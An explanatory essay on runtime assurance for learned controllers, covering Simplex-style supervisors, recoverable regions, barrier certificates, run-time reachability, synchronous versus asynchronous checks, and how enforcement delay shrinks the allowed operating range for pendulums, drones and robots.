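# Supervisors around learned controllers: allowed operating ranges, asynchronous checks and the cost of delay

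## What a supervisor around a learned controller does

Cruise control is a simple example of a control loop. The driver sets a speed, say 100 km/h. A small program reads the car's actual speed many times a second, compares it with the set speed, and opens or closes the throttle to shrink the difference. Control engineers call the program the controller, the instruction it sends to the throttle the command, and the quantities that describe the car at a given moment (here, its speed) the state. Each command changes the state, the controller measures the new state, and the next command depends on that measurement. This is called feedback, and it lets the car hold its speed on a hill even though the program has no instructions for hills.

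An engineer can read the rule in an ordinary cruise control and work out what throttle it will give at any speed. A learned controller, a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, has no such rule to read. It can outperform a hand-written controller but can also fail in ways nobody foresaw. One remedy is a supervisor, a simpler and more trusted component that monitors the learned controller and can limit, correct or replace its commands. Engineers have worked on such pairs for balancing poles, drones, cars, cooling plants, cloud servers, storage devices and network traffic. The designs differ mostly in what the supervisor checks, what it does when a check fails, and when it checks relative to the action.

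### Why testing is not enough

Testing a learned controller enough to trust it without a supervisor can take impractically long. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider passenger aircraft, where a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and testers know nothing else about it, their best prediction is an even chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing. Supporting a claim about a billion hours therefore takes about a billion hours of testing, or roughly 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

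Regulators are able to certify aircraft software because its designers understand how it works. That understanding supports strong prior confidence that the software contains no faults, and with that confidence, *n* hours of testing without a failure support a forecast of about ten times *n*. The makers can also start with a claim about only the first year of service, when few aircraft are flying, and use that year's experience to support a claim about the next. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this approach works for learned components, because nobody understands them well enough to justify the prior confidence. They accept that statistical testing could go further for systems that do not endanger life or critical assets, because the reliability target is lower.

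Even a long test covers only the inputs that the testers chose. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the error rate of a trained network as

G = Σ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} · O(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) is the right one, so the first factor is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. O(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation. A test estimates G for one mix of inputs. If a company trains and tests a learned cruise control on dry motorways and then sells the car in the mountains, the weights O(x) change and the old estimate no longer applies. An input that hardly ever occurs adds almost nothing to G, however bad the network's response.

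The usual measures of how thorough a test is also work poorly for neural networks. Testers of ordinary software can measure the share of program statements they have run. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a similar count of neurons may bear no relation to the property under test, because individual neurons have no clear meaning. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, adds the "reality gap", the difference between the environment as engineers model it at design time and the real one. This gap can make an autonomous system fail however carefully they checked it against the model.

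### What the supervisor checks

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, describes the supervisor as a function that takes the system's state and the main controller's proposed command, and outputs the command that reaches the machine. The function must keep the state within the safety limits and, subject to that, change the proposed command as little as possible. An intervention is any occasion on which the supervisor changes or replaces the learned controller's proposed command. The main controller may be a neural network, a conventional program or a person, because the function does not depend on how the proposed command was produced.

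This independence is a large part of the appeal, because developers can retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the whole safety argument. But the architecture alone does not guarantee independence. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a natural and widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions under which the independence holds.

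A check on the state has to consider whether the system can be kept safe from now on, as well as whether it is safe now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. The supervisor therefore needs to keep the system within the recoverable region, the set of states from which a fallback controller can still keep it safe. The fallback controller is the trusted controller or fixed rule that acts when the supervisor overrules the learned one. For the car, it might apply full braking. Designers keep the learned controller some distance inside the edge of the recoverable region, and this safety margin absorbs delay and error. The rest of the region is the allowed operating range, where the learned controller acts freely.

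Designers can also define the range by commands, for instance by setting a maximum throttle opening, or have the supervisor check the conditions in which the controller is running. A self-driving system cleared only for motorways should disengage on a city street, whatever command it is about to give. The supervisor can instead wait for measured outcomes. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes mobile networks in which several programs adjust shared settings and some existing safeguards restore an earlier configuration after performance has dropped. Such a check does not need a model of the network, but it reacts only after the damage has begun.

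### What it does when a check fails

Most of the time the supervisor passes the command through unchanged. When it has to act, it can clip the command, replacing it with the nearest one that the limits permit. Hobbs and colleagues note that such corrections are smooth but require more mathematics and more onboard computation. The supervisor can also hand control to the fallback, as in the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, verified one. Switching between two controllers is easier to verify but less smooth. Near the edge of the range, control may flip back and forth and wear out the actuators, and passengers will notice if a car's only correction is maximum braking. One way to prevent the flipping is to latch the switch, so that the fallback stays in charge until the system meets a separate release condition.

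The fallback need not be able to do the learned controller's job. A fallback that can only pull over and stop is good enough if stopping is safe, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. Some fallbacks handle an emergency and return control as soon as they can. Others finish the task themselves at lower performance, which amounts to switching the learned controller off. A supervisor can also respond more mildly by narrowing the allowed operating range and leaving the learned controller running within it.

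These responses can be stacked. In a nuclear power station, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, an operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe envelope, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. All three are conventional software. The limitation system is there largely to minimize emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

### When it checks

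A synchronous check must finish before the command takes effect. An asynchronous check runs on its own schedule while commands already take effect.

Suppose a controller issues a command every 20 milliseconds and a check takes 5 milliseconds. With a synchronous check, every command reaches the machine 5 milliseconds late, even though nearly all commands are harmless. With an asynchronous check, commands go out without waiting. But if the check period, the time between two successive checks, is one second, a controller that goes wrong just after a check can issue about fifty commands before the next one. The enforcement delay is the time from the start of the unsafe behaviour until the correction acts on the system, so it also includes the time the supervisor needs to compute and the correction needs to take effect. Whether this delay is tolerable depends on how fast the system changes. A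 drone without lift falls almost five metres in one second, while the temperature of a room hardly changes.

Cassar and Francalanza (2015), in *On Synchronous and Asynchronous Monitor Instrumentation for Actor-based systems*, measured how much monitoring slowed the responses of a web server with no learned part. The synchronous version paused the server at every monitored event until the monitor acknowledged it, while the asynchronous version put the events in a buffer and let the server continue. On average, the synchronous version added about 30% more overhead to response times than the asynchronous one.

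They then built a hybrid that pauses the server only at the last event before a possible violation. For example, if a program has to add one to whatever number it receives, the monitor can record the incoming number without pausing the server. Only the reply has to wait, because that is where a wrong answer would appear. The hybrid still caught violations in time, and its response-time overhead was about 15% above the asynchronous version's. These percentages come from one server on a two-core machine, so they can't be assumed to hold for a drone or a data centre. Checking selectively probably adds less delay than checking everything on other systems too.

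Asynchronous checks slow the system less than synchronous ones, but according to *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017), an asynchronous monitor usually cannot detect a violation immediately and remedy it effectively. Cassar and Francalanza mention another advantage of asynchronous monitors. If one gets stuck in an endless loop, the system keeps running, though unsupervised, instead of waiting as it would for a synchronous monitor.

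### Two kinds of cost

A supervisor can intervene when nothing is wrong, and each false intervention loses some of the skill that made the learned controller worth using. The supervisor can also miss a danger or react too late, and then harm occurs. For a given quality of measurement, tightening the allowed range reduces misses but increases false interventions.

In the best-documented example in Hobbs and colleagues, the main controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, fitted to F-16 fighters, predicts whether a recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground and takes over at the last moment. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000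 feet above the ground. Yet its developers had ranked preventing collisions last among three requirements, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot had told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

In a 1995 study of how long the system should wait before intervening, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Their behaviour and ratings led to a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that to spare does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. For lift doors, by contrast, Hobbs and colleagues remark that failing to detect a person in the way is much worse than a false alarm, since people can nearly always take the stairs instead.

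A supervisor has drawbacks even if it never intervenes. It adds parts that can fail, evidence that a certifier will want to see, and openings for an attacker. One recommendation is to do without a supervisor where a simple controller would meet the requirements, and to question the need for one where neither safety nor the mission is at stake.

### Hazards outside the rules or the measurements

A supervisor enforces only the limits that someone wrote into it. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing filters for self-driving vehicles concentrate on collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. A vehicle can respect all of these limits and still take a route that leaves it unable to reach its next checkpoint within its remaining budget. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents, reported by the City of San Francisco,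 in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, which a rule against collisions does not cover. Supervising each controller separately also doesn't help if the problem comes from how the controllers interact. Belter and Głąbowski describe a network in which one controller raises throughput and another saves energy, and each behaves reasonably, but the network as a whole gets worse.

The measurements can fail too. Ordinary faults are easier to handle than deliberate corruption, because a supervisor can check that each component is still sending signals and that the values are plausible. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor assumes random errors whose statistics the designers can characterise, but an attacker's errors are neither random nor known in advance. Under attack, the supervisor may be unable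 to evaluate its condition for switching to the fallback, so even a perfect fallback might never be activated.

### Guards that rely on learned perception

The same difficulty arises without any attacker when the supervisor perceives the world through a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby, who call supervisors guards, classify systems by whether the guard depends on such a component. An unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace is "assuredly guarded" because conventional navigation can establish where it is and conventional guidance can turn it back. A self-driving car whose guard checks each planned move against a list of nearby vehicles and pedestrians is "unassuredly guarded" if a neural network compiled the list. If the network overlooks a pedestrian, she is missing from the data of both the driving program and its guard, so the guard will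 approve a move that hits her even if its calculations are flawless.

Perception can fail even when the sensors work, as it did when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car first registered the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then kept changing her classification, switching among vehicle, bicycle, "other" and unknown. Because the label kept changing, the software never worked out a path for her, and a guard fed by that software would have had no path to check either. Bloomfield and Rushby call this car's way of combining its sensors particularly poor. They say that better methods are now in use, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

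One option is a guard with no learned parts, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. It is easier to trust than a learned guard but much cruder. Tests by the American Automobile Association found existing systems of this type somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. They can also intervene unnecessarily. For example, a learned system may recognise the object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the simple guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard.

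Another approach is to give the guard its own, separately trained perception system. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive. No feasible test can establish that the failures are independent, and some scenes are hard for any system. In San Francisco, for example, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a robotaxi, a case that probably wasn't in any training set.

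They prefer to combine a learned guard with a conventional one. The learned guard, which has separately built perception, handles most dangerous situations gently and early, and the conventional guard is a crude backup. The safety claim rests on the crude guard alone, so the learned one needs only enough evidence to show that it keeps emergency stops rare. This is sensible, but it works only if the crude guard covers every serious hazard, and emergency braking does not do that for a car in city traffic. Sometimes it is easier to change the task. In their example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own track does not need sophisticated learned perception.

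## An inverted pendulum: how the allowed range is drawn

An inverted pendulum is a pole that a motor keeps upright by moving the pole's lower end. Control engineers often test new methods on it because it is unstable. Without control the pole falls over, and once it leans too far the motor can't bring it back. A supervisor for a pendulum does not need learned perception, since ordinary sensors measure the angles directly. The remaining difficulty is deciding how far the pole may lean before the supervisor must act. Much of the work on this question uses the Simplex architecture.

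### Simplex before machine learning

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex in the 1990s so that engineers could safely replace software in a running plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant. The line manager persuaded the company not to install it, because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

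The standard way to make such systems reliable was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. This protects against a broken computer, but an error in the program affects every copy. It also makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. Their solution was to let the redundant programs differ, as long as each meets the same requirements. An oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin are redundant in this sense, because either keeps an airline passenger alive.

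A Simplex system has three parts. The complex controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The simple controller is the fallback, and engineers have verified that it keeps the plant safe when started from any state in a known set. The switching logic is the supervisor, and it switches to the simple controller when the plant is about to leave that set. The complex controller was originally a new software version, but researchers later used neural networks instead.

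In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a system for sorting lists. The system pairs bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to prove correct, with a much faster program that nobody can verify. The two programs run in separate virtual machines, which are software environments that behave like separate computers. The fast program can rearrange the list only through a verified component that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items. When the fast program finishes, the verified component checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or if the fast program misses its deadline, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

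The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that even a person could replace the program. The running time is at most the deadline plus one check and one bubble sort. The ban on changing items is as important as the final check, because without the ban a faulty program could return an ordered list of the wrong items.

A motor command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the plant after the command. The supervisor rejects the command if recovery might be impossible and otherwise lets it through, even if it is a poor one. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been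 in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

### The recoverable region of a very small plant

A plant with a single state variable is enough to show where the edge of the recoverable region comes from. Let x be the distance from balance and u the command, which must lie between −1 and 1. The plant obeys

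x′ = x + u

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. If u is zero, x grows in proportion to itself, much as a pole falls faster the further it leans. To recover from a positive x, the controller has to make x′ negative. The strongest correction available is u = −1, which gives x′ = x − 1, and this is negative only while x is below 1. At exactly 1 the correction cancels the drift and the plant stays where it is. Above 1, x grows whatever the controller does. The same reasoning applies on the negative side, so recovery is possible only while x lies strictly between −1 and 1.

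The equation also gives the time that recovery takes. From a starting point x₀ between 0 and 1, full correction produces

x(t) = 1 − (1 − x₀)eᵗ

which reaches zero at t = ln(1/(1 − x₀)). That is 0.7 time units from a start at 0.5, 2.3 from 0.9 and 4.6 from 0.99. Near the edge, recovery is slow and a small disturbance can make it impossible. The safety margin has to cover such disturbances as well as the plant's movement between checks.

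The region depends on the motor's strength and on the fallback controller. If the command could range from −2 to 2, the region would be twice as wide. If the fallback never used more than half of the available command, it could recover only from states between −0.5 and 0.5. The learned controller doesn't affect the region, so engineers can compute the region before training it.

### An ellipsoid for the pendulum

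A pendulum on a cart has four state variables: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. Separate limits on these variables would describe the recoverable region badly, because a pole that leans far to the left may be safe if it is already swinging back, while one that leans less may be impossible to recover if it is falling fast.

Engineers could simulate the fallback controller from every point on a grid and mark the points from which it recovers. *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) estimates how long this would take for a system with 11 state variables. With 100 values for each variable, the grid has 10²² points, and simulating them all at one microsecond each would take 317 million years. Even then, the real state could lie between grid points.

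Seto and Sha avoided the grid in a 1999 study of the pendulum by using a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity that keeps falling while the fallback controller is in charge, like the height of a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. For the pendulum it has the form

xᵀPx

where x is now the list of the four state variables and P is a 4-by-4 table of fixed numbers. Written out, it is a weighted sum of the squares and products of the variables. It is zero when the pendulum is balanced and positive everywhere else. The states for which xᵀPx is at most 1 form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in four dimensions. Because the quantity keeps falling under the fallback controller, a state that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside. If every state in the ellipsoid also respects the physical limits, such as the length of the track and the maximum motor voltage, then the fallback can recover from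 all of them.

Engineers find P before the system runs. They first approximate the pendulum near the upright position by a linear model, x′ = Ax + Bu, where A describes how the pendulum moves by itself and B describes how the motor affects it. From A, B and the physical limits, an optimisation program computes the largest suitable ellipsoid and a fallback rule u = Kx, which multiplies each state variable by a fixed number and adds up the results. At run time, the supervisor only has to do a few multiplications and compare the result with 1.

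### Barrier certificates

The ellipsoid method needs a linear model and a linear fallback controller. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, replace the ellipsoid with a more general function B. B must be positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every permitted starting state, and never increase while the fallback controller is in charge. Under the fallback, a plant that starts with B at or below zero can never reach an unsafe state. In the one-variable plant, if all states at a distance of 1 or more from balance count as unsafe, then B(x) = x² − 0.9 meets these conditions under full correction, so the fallback keeps the plant safe from any start within about 0.95 of balance.

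A barrier certificate does not require the plant to settle. One example in Yang and colleagues is a water tank whose level rises and falls indefinitely as its controller switches among three modes: pump on, pump off and valve open. Each mode has its own function, and a further condition ensures that switching modes cannot take the plant from a safe value to an unsafe one. Optimisation software searches for suitable polynomials but sometimes returns wrong solutions, so a second program, Z3, then looks for a state that violates the conditions.

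At each check, the supervisor uses the current state and the complex controller's command to compute every state the plant could reach before the next check. The complex controller stays in charge if all of those states are safe and the plant is certain to be in the recoverable region at the next check. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over. The proof assumes that the command stays constant between checks and that the hardware works. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) presents a later version that derives the switching rule from the certificate automatically.

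### Why computed regions are too small

Designers would rather leave out a recoverable state than include one from which the fallback cannot recover, so the regions they compute tend to be smaller than the true recoverable region, sometimes much smaller.

Part of the loss comes from the physical limit on the command. According to Bak and colleagues, the ellipsoid includes only states in which the fallback's command stays below its maximum. If the fallback rule for the one-variable plant is u = −2x, the command reaches its limit of −1 at x = 0.5, and the guarantee ends there. Beyond that point, the fallback would still push with full force and would recover from any x below 1, so the method certifies only half of the true region. The gentler rule u = −1.1x extends the certified region to about 0.91, but the plant then takes ten times as long to return to balance.

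The shape of the ellipsoid excludes more states, because it misses any corners of the true region. This loss grows with the number of variables. The largest ball that fits in a cube fills about 31% of it in four dimensions and about 0.25% in ten. Fixing the boundary offline excludes still more states, because engineers don't know which command the complex controller will give. They have to allow for the worst one and keep a buffer inside the ellipsoid, even though most commands would not move the plant towards the edge.

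More general methods use reachability analysis, which follows sets of states through time. For safety, they slightly overestimate where the plant could be at each step, and the errors accumulate. Yang and colleagues explain that this is especially harmful when computing recoverable states, because the calculation has to cover unlimited time. It may never converge, or it may converge to a region much smaller than the true one. The errors don't grow much when the calculation only has to cover the short time from one check to the next.

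### Computing reachable states at run time

Bak and colleagues combined the ellipsoid with a short calculation during operation. Their supervisor lets the pendulum leave the ellipsoid if it calculates that the fallback controller would bring the pendulum back inside without breaking a physical limit. The calculation can stop once the pendulum is back inside, because engineers have already proved that the fallback is safe there. It uses the actual state and command, so the supervisor does not need a buffer against every possible command.

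The algorithm encloses all possible states in a box. For each face of the box, it computes the greatest speed at which a nearby state could move outwards, and shifts the face accordingly. The box is certain to contain the real state but becomes too large over time. If the calculation finishes early, the algorithm repeats it with steps half as long, which usually gives a tighter box, and keeps halving the steps until the deadline. The supervisor can then use the best result.

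In Bak, Johnson and colleagues' *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2014), a run-time calculation gave a pendulum with a limited motor command a usable region 227% larger than the earlier method did, or a little over three times the size. Bak and colleagues estimated from simulations that a perfect method would have gained 247%, so the calculation recovered nearly all of the usable space that the earlier method excluded. The comparison counts states in a model of one four-variable system and does not measure how much better a complex controller would perform with the larger region, which depends on how often the controller would enter the added part.

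Every check takes computing time, and many control systems need a guaranteed upper limit on how long each calculation takes. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* reports a version of the run-time calculation with such a limit, the smallest being 32.861 milliseconds on an Infineon microcontroller. Many pendulum controllers issue a new command every few milliseconds, so on a small chip like this the calculation could not run before every command.

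### Enlarging the region during operation

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), by a group led from Graz University of Technology, describes a design that keeps the results of such calculations. It starts with a small proven region and adds to it whenever the complex controller proposes a command that would lead outside that region. In the worked example, one variable must stay between −3 and 8, and the complex controller tries to keep it as high as possible. The initial proof covers the range from −1 to 2.

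When the variable is at 2, the complex controller proposes a move that would take it to 4. The supervisor computes what the fallback controller would do from 4, finds that it would bring the variable safely down, and extends the allowed region to 4. The fallback was already safe at 4, but the first proof had not covered that state. The next proposal leads to 6. This time the check fails, because the fallback has no rule for turning back at 6 and would let the variable rise past the limit. The system then searches for a repair and finds that two "down" commands in a row bring the variable back to 4. It verifies this sequence and adds it to the fallback controller. After a second repair, the allowed region extends from −1 to 8.

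Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a pair of connected water tanks and on a car driving around simplified models of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The complex controllers were conventional programs, but the method treats them as black boxes, so it would also work with a learned one. In the water tanks, the number of new proofs generally fell over time as the region grew to fit the controller's usual behavior, but the number of interventions did not always fall. One controller kept the inflow constantly high, so the fallback had to keep closing the valve to prevent an overflow. Enlarging the region removes only unnecessary interventions. Reducing the necessary ones requires a different controller, for instance one trained with the supervisor in place.

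Each new proof covers a small block of states around the proposed one. Larger blocks require fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail because the block may contain a dangerous state. In a racetrack test of 15,000 control cycles that began with no proven region, the smallest blocks led to 2,945 extensions and 123 interventions, while blocks four times as wide led to 803 and 268.

On a desktop computer, the ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds and an extension took less than a second, but a second is a long time for a racing car. For systems without enough computing power, Maderbacher and colleagues propose that the fallback controller take over immediately while the proof runs in the background, so that the larger region is available the next time. The safety check remains synchronous and only the enlargement is asynchronous, so a late proof reduces performance but not safety.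 Repairs are much slower. Ten simulated laps with repairs took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone, so the group recommends making repairs in a simulator before deployment.

### Isolating the supervisor from a compromised controller

These proofs all assume that the supervisor and the fallback controller run as designed. A neural network usually runs on a large operating system with a lot of third-party code, and an attacker who gains control of that system might disable a supervisor on the same computer. Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time.

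Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built two systems intended to meet these requirements on a single chip. They used a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one computer into separate virtual machines. One runs the neural network on Linux, and the other runs the supervisor and the fallback controller. Only the second can read the safety-critical sensors or drive the motors. It sends measurements to the Linux side, receives proposed commands, and decides whether to use them. The hypervisor also reserves memory bandwidth and separates the processor's caches so that heavy work on the Linux side cannot slow the supervisor down. Three of the researchers have a financial interest in the company that makes the hypervisor.

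The first test system was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and the pole swings freely at the arm's end. The learned controller was a small network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. The fallback was a linear controller. The supervisor computed xᵀPx every 2 milliseconds, and when the value reached 1, the fallback took over until it fell below 0.1. The supervisor also switched to the fallback if the network's commands stopped arriving on time. In Nesti and colleagues' example, the network drove the pole towards instability after a strong push. The supervisor switched to the fallback, which brought the pole back, and then reactivated the network.

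This supervisor checks only the present state. A full guarantee would require it to predict the next one, since a single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left the prediction out because time and computing resources were limited and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated starts from points on the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered from every point they tested. These results make the shortcut plausible for this pendulum, but they do not prove that checking only the present state is enough.

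The study times the parts of a switch but gives no single figure for the whole. Over 10,000 samples on the pendulum, computing xᵀPx took at most 0.38 microseconds and the switching logic at most 3.12 microseconds. The decision therefore adds almost nothing to the delay, which comes mainly from the 2 milliseconds between checks and the 4 milliseconds between motor commands. The full path through the neural network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest case finished only 24 microseconds before the 4-millisecond deadline, so the supervisor has to watch for late commands as well as dangerous states.

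In the second system, a network trained by trial and error in simulation drove a small rover along a corridor. No simple equation covers all the ways a rover can hit something, so the supervisor used distances measured by a laser scanner. An obstacle in the outer of three zones around the rover limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second, and one in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person released it. Nesti and colleagues set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor sent a stop command within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. At its top speed of about 3 metres per second, the rover travels about 30 centimetres in that time, before it starts to brake.

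To simulate an attack, Nesti and colleagues doubled the network's speed commands from outside, raising the maximum request from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved more and repeatedly entered the outer two zones, where the supervisor limited its speed, but it reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. The researchers concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack. It tested the speed limits, but nobody tried to break through the hypervisor, so the evidence for the isolation is mainly its design. The side zones were deliberately small, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor about two metres wide. Part of the justification for this was that the network could never request more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack removed that limit, and one successful run is weak evidence that the side zones are wide enough without it.

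The isolation also required more hardware and engineering work. On the pendulum, the trusted side needed one of the chip's four processor cores, but on the rover it needed two. The scanner, camera, motors and internet connection shared a small number of ports, which the group had to divide between the two virtual machines. The group also needed several attempts to get the communication between the machines right.

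## A drone and a heavy robot: how a late check narrows the range

The test pendulum's supervisor checked its state every 2 milliseconds, so the pole hardly moved between checks. Supervisors for drones and large robots often check less frequently, because they may have to estimate where the machine is, compare its position with a map and predict its motion. The machine keeps moving during this work, so the allowed operating range has to be smaller to leave room for that movement. How much smaller depends on how long the delay is, how the machine moves and the worst command the learned controller can give.

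### The distance a drone needs to stop

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 5 metres per second and can accelerate or brake at 4 metres per second squared. Braking from speed v at rate a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which is 3.1 metres here. A supervisor that reacts instantly can let the drone fly at this speed until it is 3.1 metres from the wall.

Now suppose there is an enforcement delay of L seconds. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates towards the wall for the whole delay. The drone covers vL + aL²/2 in that time and reaches a speed of v + aL, from which it still has to brake. The total distance is

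d = v²/2a + 2vL + aL²

The drone needs 5.3 metres to stop with a delay of 0.2 seconds, and 17.1 metres with a delay of one second. The term 2vL adds the most. Half of it is the distance the drone would have covered at its original speed, and the other half is extra braking distance, because the drone speeds up during the delay. A designer who ignored this acceleration would allow 8.1 metres for a one-second delay, less than half of what the drone needs.

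The same formula gives the speed limit for a known amount of free space. With 10 metres free, the supervisor can permit 8.9 metres per second with no delay, 7.4 with a 0.2-second delay, and 2.6 with a one-second delay. A delay means the drone has to fly more slowly even if its learned controller never makes a mistake, because the supervisor has to allow for the worst command at every moment.

### Trading command strength for delay

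The small plant from the pendulum section, x′ = x + u, shows what a designer can do about a delay that cannot be shortened. As before, full-strength commands are −1 and 1, and the fallback can recover the plant from any x strictly between them. Suppose that a limiter keeps the learned controller's commands between −c and c. If the learned controller pushes outwards as hard as it can for a delay of L, a plant that started at x₀ reaches

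x(L) = (x₀ + c)eᴸ − c

This must stay below 1 for the fallback to be able to recover the plant. The upper edge of the allowed range is therefore

(1 + c)e⁻ᴸ − c

| Delay L | Edge for c = 1 | Edge for c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

If the learned controller can use full-strength commands, a delay of 0.5 removes almost four fifths of the range. A delay of 0.69 removes all of it, because even from perfect balance the learned controller could push the plant beyond recovery before the fallback acts. Cutting the command limit c to 0.2 moves the edge of the range back out to 0.53 at a delay of 0.5. A tighter limit therefore makes delay less harmful, but delay shrinks the range whatever the limit, because the plant drifts outwards by itself.

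With the weaker commands (c at 0.2), the learned controller can't bring the plant back once x is above 0.2, because the drift is stronger than its strongest correction. Between 0.2 and 0.53 it is allowed to act, but it can only slow the drift, and the fallback will eventually have to take over. The weaker commands are still worthwhile for a task that rarely needs strong ones near the edge.

The limit also has to hold for every command, so a trusted component must apply it before the command takes effect. This takes little computation, because the component only compares the command with two fixed numbers. A designer can therefore combine a synchronous limit on commands with a slower, asynchronous check on where the machine is heading.

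### How SOTER switches between controllers

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming framework for robots that applies this kind of worst-case reasoning. The programmer supplies an unverified controller, such as a learned one, along with a verified fallback, a check period Δ and two tests on the robot's state. A compiler uses these to generate the supervisor, called the decision module.

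The two controllers and the decision module run as separate processes, each on its own schedule. They exchange data, such as the drone's position or its next target, by publishing messages. Both controllers keep computing commands, and the decision module selects which controller's commands reach the motors by enabling one output and disabling the other.

SOTER uses two regions, one inside the other. The "safe" region contains the states that meet the safety requirement. The "safer" region is a smaller set well inside it. Every Δ, the decision module reads the current state and applies the following rules:

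- If the fallback is in control and the state is in the safer region, the learned controller takes over.
- If the learned controller is in control and any sequence of commands could take the system out of the safe region within 2Δ, the fallback takes over.
- In all other cases, control stays where it is.

The look-ahead covers every command the learned controller can give, however unlikely. This is pessimistic, but it means the designers only need to know the range of the controller's possible outputs.

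### Why the look-ahead spans two periods

Looking ahead by one period is not enough, even though the decision module checks again at the end of it. In the small plant, let Δ be 0.1 and let the learned controller use commands up to full strength. Looking ahead by 0.1 puts the edge of the allowed range at 0.81. If a check finds the plant at 0.80, the learned controller stays in charge, and by the next check it can have pushed the plant to 0.99. The decision module then switches to the fallback, but the fallback is a separate process, and up to another 0.1 may pass before it runs. During this time the learned controller's last command stays in force and pushes the plant past 1, where recovery is impossible.

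Looking ahead by two periods, or 0.2, moves the edge in to 0.64. A plant just inside 0.64 can reach at most 0.81 by the next check, and from there it takes at least another 0.1 to reach 1. The two periods cover the wait for the check and then the wait for the fallback.

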